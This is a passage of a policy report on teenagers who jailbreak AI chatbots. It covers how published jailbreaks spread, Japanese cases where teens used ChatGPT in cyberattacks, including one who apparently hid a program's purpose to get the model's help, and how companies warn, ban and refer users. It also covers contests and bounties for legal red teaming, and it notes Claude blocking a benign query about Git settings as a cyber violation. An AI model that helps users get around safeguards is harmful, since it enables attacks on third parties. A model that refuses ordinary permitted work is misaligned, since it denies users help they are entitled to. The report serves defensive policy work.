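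Some jailbreaks do harm other people. One interviewee described a children's story website that showed pictures of beheaded people after someone manipulated the model behind it. Jailbreaks can also expose other people's personal information or help someone bully a classmate. In these cases, a message about victims would be honest and probably more convincing than a general claim that jailbreaking is harmful.

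The legal difference affects warnings in a similar way. British police could truthfully tell people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. A teenager who jailbreaks a chatbot through his own account has probably broken the company's rules, but it is much less clear whether he has broken any law. A developer that exaggerates the legal risk in a warning could lose his trust.

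### Developers can see attempts that police would miss

Developers that run their models on their own servers can observe jailbreak attempts much more closely than police can observe hacking. Few young hackers ever become suspects, whereas every attempt to jailbreak a hosted model goes to the developer, which can compare it with earlier prompts from the same account and respond within seconds.

If deterrence theory is right that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, a mild response to nearly every attempt could deter more jailbreaking than a harsh response to a few. But nobody has tested this on jailbreakers. A quick response could also encourage more attempts, since people who enjoy testing limits may treat each refusal as a new challenge.

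A developer that sees a prompt may still not recognise it as a jailbreak, because some jailbreaks get past the safeguards by looking like ordinary requests. The developer may not know who is behind an account or how old they are, and has to avoid accusing novelists and people whose requests the chatbot misunderstood. It also can't see prompts to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers.

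### Why publishing matters more than trying

A pupil who guesses a teacher's password can share it with classmates, but it opens only that teacher's accounts. A published jailbreak may work for anyone who can reach the same model. If 10,000 people read a post containing one, and one reader in 1,000 wants to use it to commit a serious crime, the author has helped ten would-be criminals, even if he meant no harm. His motives may help predict whether he will commit a crime himself, but not what his readers will do.

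Hackers share their discoveries too. A booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, lets thousands of customers use its operator's skills, but the operator has to keep servers running, and police can seize the site. A jailbreak is only text, so it can keep circulating after its author has lost interest or a police officer has talked to him. Persuading him to stop may therefore come too late to keep others from using it.

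Jailbreaks tend to stop working as developers update their models, and several of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were used to this. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as saying that an attack's exact wording is unlikely to transfer between models, although the general strategies last longer. When a developer fixes a hosted model, the fix protects all its users at once, whereas a flaw in ordinary software can survive for years on computers whose owners never install the update. Flaws in open-weight models can persist in the same way, since nobody can force people to replace the copies they have downloaded.

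If jailbreaks still took about three weeks to spread from forums to other websites, a developer that read the forums would often have time to act. It would have more time if whoever found the jailbreak reported it privately and waited before publishing it. An intervention could therefore be valuable even if the teenager kept jailbreaking as often as before but stopped publishing what he found. Evaluating a programme only by the number of jailbreak attempts would miss this benefit.

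### Teenagers who have used AI in crime

Teenagers have already used AI to commit crimes, but cases in which a jailbreak clearly mattered are hard to find. Some of the best-documented cases come from Japan, and the three below all involve ChatGPT.

In February 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported that police had arrested three boys aged 14 to 16. Police believe the boys used other people's login details to obtain about 2,500 Rakuten Mobile phone lines and sold them for cryptocurrency worth about ¥7.5 million (roughly $50,000). The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reports that they had allegedly bought more than 3 billion sets of IDs and passwords from a contact on Telegram. They developed their program with ChatGPT, according to AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025).

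Reports of the case don't mention a jailbreak, and the boys may not have needed one. Software that fills in forms automatically has many legitimate uses, so a chatbot might write it for anyone. The scheme was criminal because it used stolen passwords, which came from a person rather than a chatbot.

A January 2025 attack on the company behind Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes, may have involved a jailbreak. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that a 17-year-old from Osaka admitted obtaining about 7.25 million sets of members' information with a program he created using ChatGPT. He told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun. He had announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. Police believe he got ChatGPT's help by hiding what the program was for. The AI Incident Database, a public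 collection of cases in which AI caused harm, contains a similar account.

If ChatGPT would have refused an honest request, his prompts were a jailbreak. But that claim rests on what police believe about the prompts. It is also unclear how much harder the attack would have been without the chatbot, because he had been programming since elementary school.

The case also shows how others can reuse a finished program. In July 2026 police arrested an 18-year-old over the same attack, and Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that someone had shared the Osaka boy's program in a group chat. The 18-year-old denies some of the allegations. Investigators think others may have taken part, including a boy then in the sixth year of elementary school. Anyone who had the program no longer needed ChatGPT or a jailbreak, so fixing the model afterwards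 would not have stopped them.

Both older suspects had done well in cyber security competitions. The Osaka boy had won an award, and the 18-year-old had once finished third. Their cases show that a talented teenager can do well in legal contests and still be arrested, though two cases can't show whether competitions prevent crime.

The most recent case involves a 15-year-old who allegedly cancelled more than 46,000 subscriptions to Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, in November 2025. According to Antoniuk's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*, the boy found a flaw by analysing the service's network traffic and used ChatGPT to build a program that exploited it. The operator had to suspend the service for more than a month. The boy told police that he had no grudge against the company and enjoyed analysing network communications. Adnkronos'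 *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reports that when the company blocked him, he changed his IP address (the number that identifies a connection) about 30 times to continue. Again, the reports mention no jailbreak.

The Osaka boy and the 15-year-old fit the usual path into hacking: they took an early interest in computers, taught themselves and enjoyed finding flaws. They look more like young hackers who used a new tool than like hobbyist jailbreakers who moved on to crime. Police came across the Osaka boy while investigating another group of minors, and traced the 15-year-old through communication records after the company complained. Neither case suggests that the developer's access to their prompts led to the arrest.

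Police solved these cases and chose to announce them, so we can't tell from them how common such crimes are. They would not include a teenager who committed a crime with the help of a jailbreak and wasn't caught.

### How much harm a jailbreak makes possible

Many hobbyist jailbreaks probably do no harm. Inie and colleagues heard about challenges such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Others were more serious, such as getting a recipe for an illegal drug. The danger of such an answer depends on whether it is correct, whether the person could have found it elsewhere, and how much work remains to act on it.

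*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best experiment on this question. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so the first group had something close to what a successful jailbreak would provide.

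Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help with some steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

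A jailbreak of a mid-2025 model would therefore probably not have enabled a curious 16-year-old to make a virus. He would also have needed a laboratory, which the researchers provided to the trial's participants. But so few participants finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit, and AI models have become much more capable since. Someone who already has laboratory skills might gain more from a model than these novices did.

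The result is a poor guide to hacking, which doesn't require lab work such as keeping cells alive. If a model writes a working attack program, the user only has to run it, and an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, can run it for the user. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an amateur had compromised more than a dozen companies with the help of such agents. One case can't show how many of them the hacker could have broken into without AI, but it suggests that attackers' lack of skill protects companies less than it used to.

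The harm from a jailbreak depends heavily on its subject and on the model. A method that only produced rude stories in 2023 could be far more dangerous on a model that can break into networks, even if the teenager who posted it had the same motives as before. Developers therefore have good reason to treat a jailbreak for cyberattacks more seriously than one for swearing.

### Which findings about hackers carry over

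The research on motives and friends probably applies best to jailbreakers. Mentors, lawful competitions and recognition for reporting flaws privately could plausibly help them as much as hackers, though nobody has shown that these measures reduce offending in either group. The warnings in Prichard's trials on fake pornography sites are also relevant, since a developer can show a message when someone attempts a jailbreak. However, the deterrent messages relied on a threat of arrest that would often be empty for jailbreakers.

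The studies of booter seizures are relevant mainly to websites that offer ready-made jailbreaks as a service. Closing one of these sites might inconvenience its customers for a few weeks, but it would do little to stop people from copying jailbreaks from a forum. The evidence on prosecution and diversion applies to teenagers who use a model to commit a crime, and hardly at all to those who have only broken a company's rules. For most teenagers who have only broken the rules, even a police visit would be net-widening.

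Applying the figures on how many young hackers stop to jailbreakers would be risky. Many teenagers may lose interest in jailbreaking within months, perhaps faster than hackers do, because it takes little commitment. Others may continue into adulthood because it is easy, common among adults and rarely punished. Developers could investigate this by counting later attempts from the same accounts. That would reveal much more than criminal records, but teenagers who opened new accounts or switched to another company's model would appear to have stopped.

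## What should an AI company do when it detects a young jailbreaker?

An AI company that detects a jailbreak attempt can warn the user, restrict or ban their account, tell their parents, or call the police. The company usually knows much less about the user than a visiting police officer would, so it can easily accuse the wrong person.

### What companies do now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" in ChatGPT and the company's other products. The ban on unsolicited testing seems to cover even a hobbyist who looks for flaws to report them. Users who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties, and they can appeal.

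The model first refuses the request, and the company may then send a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters among the common reasons for a warning. A warning does not suspend the account, but further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Anthropic also warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules and may ban them for repeated violations, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

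For some dangerous subjects, OpenAI can temporarily suspend an account as a step between a warning and a ban. ChatGPT can end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026)). People who ask for child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeated requests can lead to permanent removal (EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026)). OpenAI does not specify whether its restrictions for jailbreakers include a temporary pause.

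Bans are very common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported country. Anthropic does not break them down by reason or age, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreakers it banned or how many of those were teenagers.

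### How companies work out who is under 18

Companies disagree about whether teenagers should use their chatbots. OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT and applies separate rules to those aged 13 to 17, according to heise online's *Youth protection*. Google's Gemini has similar rules, though the minimum age varies by country (ConductAtlas' *Google Gemini · Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026)). Claude is only for adults, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists "Under-18 usage" as a reason for a ban.

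Since users can lie about their date of birth, companies also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave. The model may also use the general topics of conversation (*Age prediction in ChatGPT*). When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the teenage settings. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes the images within seven days. Google looks at the age of the account, its activity and whether it has a payment method. Anthropic uses age information from app stores in some US states (*Minimum age requirement access restriction*).

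These age estimates mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who saw the identity check as an invasion of privacy. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind and partially sighted users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused his account because it thought he was a child, and that the face check kept failing.

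OpenAI gives no error rate in either of its explanations, but even a good age-estimation system can misclassify many people. Suppose 10 per cent of users are under 18, and a system correctly flags 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people flagged would be adults. It would also treat ten teenagers as adults.

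A company can avoid much of this problem by giving the same early response to jailbreakers of every age. Grosse and Ebert found no significant age difference in jailbreaking among British adults, and a polite warning that suits a 15-year-old should suit a 40-year-old too. Age matters when the company decides whether to contact a parent or the police.

Age limits can also lead teenagers to jailbreak. ChatGPT's teenage settings restrict violent role play, for example, so a 16-year-old may try to get past a refusal that an adult would not get. Such an attempt is weak evidence of bad intentions. On Claude, a teenager whose age is discovered loses the account, so the company can no longer influence them through its messages.

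### A graduated response

No company appears to have published results from a response designed for young jailbreakers. The table sets out one possible response, based mostly on research about other groups.

| Step | When to use it | Best available support |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message with the refusal | First clear attempt | Randomised trials of warnings, on adult men |
| Message that names a legal outlet | Further attempts | Interviews and surveys about motives |
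| Short, automatic limit on the account | Attempts continue | Deterrence theory and studies of booter seizures |
| Review by a person | Before any lasting penalty, or at once if the request is dangerous | Known errors in automated decisions |
| Referral to police | Signs of real harm | Victims' need for protection, and the risks of net-widening |

The company should not take every user through every step. If someone asks for a program to break into a named hospital, a human reviewer should look at the account immediately. A boy who spends a whole evening getting a chatbot to swear may never need more than the first message.

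### What the first messages should contain

The full-screen warnings in Prichard's trials had much clearer effects than police search adverts, which are easier to ignore. A jailbreak warning should therefore interrupt the conversation, because a line of small print under the refusal would probably do less.

The message should name the rule without revealing what triggered it, because a user who knows the trigger can disguise the next attempt. It might read, "This looks like an attempt to get around our safeguards, which our rules don't allow. If we have misunderstood, please tell us." It should not threaten arrest unless the request itself is plainly criminal, because the Pornhub project showed how much an official-looking warning can frighten people who meant no harm.

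Such people will certainly receive some of the warnings. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Helton asked Claude's coding tool about patterns in the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude blocked the request as a violation of its rules on cyber security. The company loses nothing by saying that the warning may be mistaken, and doing so should annoy these users less.

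Some teenagers may treat a warning as a trophy and post a screenshot of it, though nobody has measured how often this happens. Companies can keep warnings dull by avoiding dramatic language and leaving out any count of previous warnings, which could look like a score. They could also search forums for screenshots and change any wording that people seem to collect.

A second message can offer the user an alternative, such as reporting flaws privately. This fits what is known about motives, because a user who wants a challenge or recognition might get either that way. It may be better to save the offer for repeated attempts, since many first-time flags will be misunderstandings and advertising jailbreak hunting to everyone could interest people who had never thought of it.

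Parts of this already exist. Claude users can report jailbreaks by email, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*. The message that blocked Helton linked to a scheme that lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions. But that scheme requires a paid plan (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026)), and minors aren't allowed to use Claude anyway. OpenAI's explanation of its warnings tells users to read the rules and write prompts that follow them, but doesn't mention a legal way to test the model.

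Pointing a teenager to a bounty or contest that then rejects him could be worse than offering nothing, because he would learn that the offer was not meant for him. Where no bounty or contest accepts people his age, the model can still suggest a legal version of what he asked for. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* confirms that all users may ask the company's generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. A chatbot open to teenagers could offer the same help to a boy who has just asked it to attack someone else's website.

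Few users are likely to accept, judging by the response to the Pornhub chatbot. Jailbreakers might respond more often because they have less to be ashamed of. Even a low response rate could be worthwhile if a few of those who respond would otherwise have published a working jailbreak.

### Why a temporary limit should be short

A brief pause makes it inconvenient to keep jailbreaking without ending the company's contact with the user. The booter seizures suggest that inconvenience can deter casual offenders for a while, and deterrence theory supports penalties that are small but nearly certain.

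If the company blocks an account for 24 hours after a fifth clear jailbreak attempt, an innocent user loses a day and the block ends by itself. With a longer suspension, an innocent user would need a quick appeal, which companies can't always provide. Anthropic, for example, tells banned users that its replies are taking longer than normal.

Companies could also restrict only the features that make the jailbreak dangerous. A teenager who keeps asking for attack programs could lose access to tools that run code but still get help with his history essay. This would make the penalty fairer and give him less reason to open a second account.

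A user who knows that five attempts lead to a one-day pause may decide that the attempts are worth it. Vooren and colleagues suspected that Halt's assignments worked in a similar way, like a small fine. The company could vary the length of the pause or explain it as a safety measure, but it would have to test whether either works.

### What should a person check?

The company should have someone read the relevant part of the conversation before it permanently bans a user or contacts their parents or the police. A reviewer can often tell that the user was writing a novel, or was a pupil arguing with a badly designed filter.

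Successful appeals show that some bans are mistakes, but not how many. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of those appealed. In the previous half-year it overturned 1,700 of 52,000, or about 3 per cent. People who know they broke the rules may be less likely to appeal, so the error rate among all banned users could be much lower than 11 per cent. But some wrongly banned users never appeal, and teenagers may be less willing than adults to argue with a company.

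Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, which is too many to review individually. At five minutes each, the reviews would take more than 650 people working eight hours a day. Short automatic limits would let reviewers concentrate on the cases with serious consequences.

Reviewers should judge what the user tried to do, not guess whether he will become a criminal. The meta-analysis by Wissink and colleagues showed that risk factors for hacking are much too weak to predict that. OpenAI itself forbids customers to use its products to predict, based solely on profiling or personal traits, whether someone will commit a crime.

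### Should the company tell his parents?

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's, but the parents cannot read the teenager's conversations. Since July 2026, the company has also alerted linked parents when it bans their child for violent activity, according to an update in its *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025) ("Introducing parental controls"). It does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. If its systems detect that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, trained staff review the case before contacting the parents.

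Companies have good reason to involve parents in serious cases. Parental oversight seemed to influence whether the hackers interviewed by Leukfeldt and colleagues kept offending, and a parent can supervise a boy in ways a chatbot cannot. But teenagers ask chatbots about sex, illness and problems at home, so an alert that included the conversation could do more damage than the jailbreak. Parents would also learn to ignore alerts if they often received them for swearing.

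A sensible compromise would be to tell the teenager first and contact a parent only after a reviewer has found a serious risk. The alert could describe the type of behaviour without quoting the chat. Alerts would still miss many of the teenagers who most need supervision, because someone must first link the parent's account to the teenager's. Parents who leave a teenager unsupervised online for most of the day, as happened with Flowers and Jubair, seem unlikely to have set up parental controls.

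### When to involve the police

A shooting in Canada shows what can happen when a company sets its threshold for reporting users to police too high. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an 18-year-old's account, and the company banned it after human review but did not tell police. In February 2026, she allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

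In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the suspect had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public.

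OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but published no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Regular reports are due from early 2027. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting two conversations to police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for doing so.

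The Canadian case concerned violence, and it would be a mistake to apply the same threshold to jailbreaking. Good reasons to refer a jailbreaker include a threat to a particular person, stolen data, or signs that he has used an attack program on someone else's system. Getting past a safeguard is not a good enough reason by itself. A company also can't control what happens after a referral. British police might invite a 15-year-old to a workshop, while police elsewhere might press for prosecution.

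If a company reports only such cases, police can still investigate the others. OpenAI gives governments user data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency that risks death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). An officer who traces a cyberattack to a teenager can therefore seek the teenager's chats through the courts.

### Where banned users can go

A banned user can open another account, switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model, which he may not need to jailbreak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

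A banned user who switched to an open-weight model would lose some capability, but not for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on cyber (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). If the gap stays at six or seven months, then about half a year after the ban, an open-weight model will match the closed model he lost.

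The best open-weight models are still less convenient than a chatbot. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips took up to a year to match the frontier, so a teenager who relies on his own computer may be further behind it. Some uses are also expensive. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

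Many banned users may give up, just as most customers of the seized booters did not follow them to new addresses. But bans may work best on the users who worry companies least, because a curious beginner might lose interest if he had to install a model himself, while a skilled and determined teenager probably would not.

The company also can no longer warn a user who leaves, offer him a legal outlet or notice that he has moved from jokes to stolen passwords. A permanent ban for a harmless jailbreak gives up that contact for almost no benefit. It makes more sense when someone is trying to do serious damage and the company's model is much more capable than the alternatives, because delaying him by six months could then protect victims.

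### Trials that police could never run

A company could test these responses by assigning them to users at random. Half the users who make a clear jailbreak attempt might receive an ordinary refusal, and the other half a refusal with a warning. The company could then compare the two groups' behavior over the next three months. In later trials, it could compare different wordings of the warning, or a warning with and without a legal outlet.

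The number of accounts needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the share of each group with the outcome. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, which limits the chance of a false alarm when the responses are equally good. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

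If the systems flag 30 per cent of warned accounts again, and a better message would reduce this to 25 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 accounts per group. Anthropic bans about 2,500 accounts every hour, which is enough for both groups. Most of those users may not be jailbreakers, but a large company should be able to find enough people for such a trial quickly. It could even detect a fall from 30 to 28 per cent with about 8,100 accounts per group.

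Police have far fewer people to study, and the outcome they care about is much rarer. If 1.14 per cent of young people would commit another computer offence, the benchmark the National Crime Agency used, and a programme halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,100 people per group to detect the change. Cyber Choices received 1,041 referrals in a little over seven years, so recruiting both groups at that pace would take nearly 60 years.

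In a company trial, a person with two accounts might end up in both groups, and friends may show each other their messages. Either would make the groups' results more alike. Age estimates are uncertain, so a result for "teenagers" would include some adults. Since many participants would be minors, independent researchers should review the plan and publish the results even if the warning fails.

### Fewer flags may mean better hiding

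The easiest outcome to measure is whether the company's systems flag an account again, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 users try another jailbreak, whether or not they see a warning. If the detector catches 75 per cent of the unwarned users who try again, it will flag 300. If warned users learn to disguise their attempts and the detector catches only 62.5 per cent of them, it will flag 250. The warning would appear to have reduced jailbreaking, even though just as many users were still trying.

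A better measure is the share of accounts whose users later obtain something seriously harmful, whether or not the live system detected it. The company could run a second, more thorough detector over conversations from both groups. Reviewers who don't know which message each user received could then check a small random sample, including conversations that neither detector flagged. These checks would intrude on the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong, so the sample should be no larger than necessary and contain no names.

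The company should also compare how many users in each group leave, since someone who has moved to an open-weight model would otherwise be counted as a success. It should check how many jailbreaks from each group appear on public forums and how many users report them privately, since a count of attempts would miss both.

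## Which legal routes into AI red teaming are open to teenagers?

Several of the best-known contests and bounties for jailbreaks accept only adults, although some ordinary hacking contests admit 13-year-olds. These age limits matter because a warning that points teenagers to a legal way of testing AI models helps only those old enough to take part.

### Bounties for jailbreaks

The largest rewards are for jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000. A universal jailbreak works on many questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), an earlier round, required a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions about biological safety. People had to apply, and the programme is now permanent and private. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000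 for universal jailbreaks of filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Whatever their age rules, these programmes are unsuitable for a 15-year-old because participants have to try to get an AI model to help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's bounty also involves using Claude, which is only for adults.

Bug bounties offer little to a teenager who has got a chatbot to swear. OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, but it does not cover jailbreaks. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google's bounty for AI products covers three of the company's four categories of prompt attack, and Google directs reports of forbidden content to a separate channel.

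A teenager can still report a jailbreak without being paid. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites people to email it jailbreaks with enough detail to reproduce them. But a 15-year-old who mentions his age would be admitting that he broke Claude's age limit, and Anthropic could ban him for it. Reporting anonymously would avoid this but make it hard to credit him. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only three allow anonymity, including the form Anthropic uses on the bounty platform HackerOne.

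Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that many people who research AI flaws did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes. They think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media. A teenager with no contacts in the field is even less likely to find the right reporting form.

### Contests and their age rules

The AI security company Gray Swan runs the Arena, a website where people compete to jailbreak models. In mid-2025, participants had to be at least 18. Gray Swan relaunched the site in October 2026 with a $300,000 challenge, and its *Latest News* describes the new version as "more accessible to people of all backgrounds", which may not include minors. The security company CrowdStrike limited its $100,000 AI security challenge in August and September 2026 to people who had reached the age of majority where they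 lived. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence also required participants in its *Counter-terrorism Bias Bounty* contest to be at least 18.

HackAPrompt was more open. Prompt Labs' *Terms of Service for the “HackAPrompt” Competition* set no minimum age in 2023, but warned that the models might produce offensive text. In May 2025 Learn Prompting launched a second edition, sponsored by OpenAI, with more than $100,000 in prizes. It opened with a track on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives, which an organiser would have good reason to close to children.

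Teenagers can't easily avoid the age limits by going to security conferences. Gray Swan held a short jailbreaking contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, but entrants had to accept the company's terms of service, so its adults-only rule presumably applied.

Organisers can admit minors, as some ordinary hacking contests already do. Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF, a capture-the-flag contest, is open from the age of 13 and asks for a parent's email address from anyone under 18 who registers. Under its *Competition Rules*, not every participant is eligible for a prize. MITRE's *2026 eCTF Participant Agreement* (2025) also admits US citizens from the age of 13 to a contest in attacking and defending small devices.

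| Route | Minimum age | Parental consent | Reward | Publication and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's Arena (2025 terms) | 18 | Does not help | Cash prizes | No sharing of jailbreaks before the prizes go out |
| CrowdStrike's challenge (2026) | Age of majority | Does not help | $100,000 in total | Void in some places |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | 18, to use Claude | Does not help | Up to $25,000 | Anthropic's general policy asks researchers to agree on timing |
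| HackAPrompt (2023) | None stated | Not mentioned | Cash and other prizes | Organiser planned to publish all entries without names |
| picoCTF (ordinary hacking) | 13 | Required under 18 | Prizes for some | Parent's email address needed |

The law does not seem to rule out paying minors. Liquid AI's *Hackathon Rules & Terms* let people under 18 enter its programming contests and claim prizes with a parent's consent. DARPA's *Terms and Conditions* for a US military research contest on treating casualties admit all ages on a similar condition. Organisers of jailbreaking contests may worry more about what the models will produce than about paying minors. If so, a contest with safer targets could have a lower age limit.

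### What teenagers have found when they tested AI

Two research teams have asked teenagers to find faults in AI systems, mostly through algorithm auditing, which means giving a system many inputs and looking for patterns in its outputs. Auditing differs from jailbreaking because an auditor may find a biased or wrong answer without getting past any safeguard.

The most thorough study, *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025), describes a two-week summer workshop at a science centre in the United States, where 14 teenagers aged 14 or 15 tested the model behind TikTok's image filters. In the first week, each group ran only about 30 tests of filters their peers had made, too few to support firm conclusions.

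In the second week the group worked together to test whether the model reinforced stereotypes about occupations. One boy had noticed that the prompt "tennis player" turned a picture of a Black woman into a White woman, while "basketball player" turned her into a Black man. The group wrote four prompts for each of 25 occupations and applied every prompt to 12 pictures, which made 1,200 tests. Then they split up to analyse the results.

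The researchers analysed the same images and reached similar conclusions. One pair of teenagers reported that 91.7 per cent of the carpenters looked like men, compared with 94 per cent in the researchers' analysis. Another pair thought 80 per cent of the fast-food workers looked feminine, compared with the researchers' 75 per cent. Five of the six groups also looked at age, which professional audits rarely do. This was a good choice because signs of age changed in about 47 per cent of the images, while apparent race changed in only 13 per cent.

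The teenagers had plenty of help from staff, who proposed the final wording of the hypothesis, chose the pictures and set up the spreadsheet. The researchers also checked the teenagers' conclusions against the teenagers' own data, so the comparison is better evidence about their analysis than about their choice of tests. Still, the study is good evidence that, with support, 14-year-olds can do the careful, repetitive testing that makes up much of red teaming.

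In an earlier workshop, 13 teenagers of the same age audited machine-learning projects that their peers had built. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) reports, based on interviews before and after, that by the end all 13 could identify biases and suggest what in the data or design had caused them. *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of work into a lesson plan: form a hypothesis, choose inputs, run the tests, analyse the results and report them.

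A third study, *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025), came closer in spirit to jailbreaking. Seventeen teenagers aged 13 to 17 attended a two-hour workshop. In two rounds, they tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search-bar suggestions. Breaking a system meant getting an output they thought was wrong or potentially harmful, or simply disagreed with. They earned $10 an hour and had to keep their prompts suitable for school.

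All 17 succeeded, and the researchers agreed with all 32 successes the teenagers logged. The definition of success was generous, so this is weak evidence of how well they would do against a model's safeguards. Their hobbies and age helped. A girl who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated picture were impossible, and others tested slang that few adults would know. Teenagers might be especially useful for checking the settings developers design for their age group, since they know how their classmates insult each other.

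After a 15-minute lesson on bias, the share of prompts about race, gender and other aspects of identity rose from 11 to 48 per cent. Solyst and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper understanding, but the lesson had just shown participants examples of that kind, so they may have been following those examples.

Nobody took part in these studies because of jailbreaking or hacking. Many came through science and technology programmes, and 15 of the 17 participants in the study by Solyst and colleagues were girls, whereas hardly any of the people referred to Cyber Choices were. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone behaved better online afterwards. But *Rapid Testing, Duck Lips, and Tilted Cameras* (Vogelstein, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes teenagers testing AI image filters without being asked, so a workshop might appeal to some who would never join a science club.

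### What company safe harbours protect

Someone who tests a model without an invitation risks losing his account, even if he plans to report what he finds. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from bans, lawsuits or prosecution if they follow set conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper led by Longpre, asked AI companies to make two such promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed established rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. The second probably matters more to hobbyists, because a company is far more likely to close a teenager's account than to sue him.

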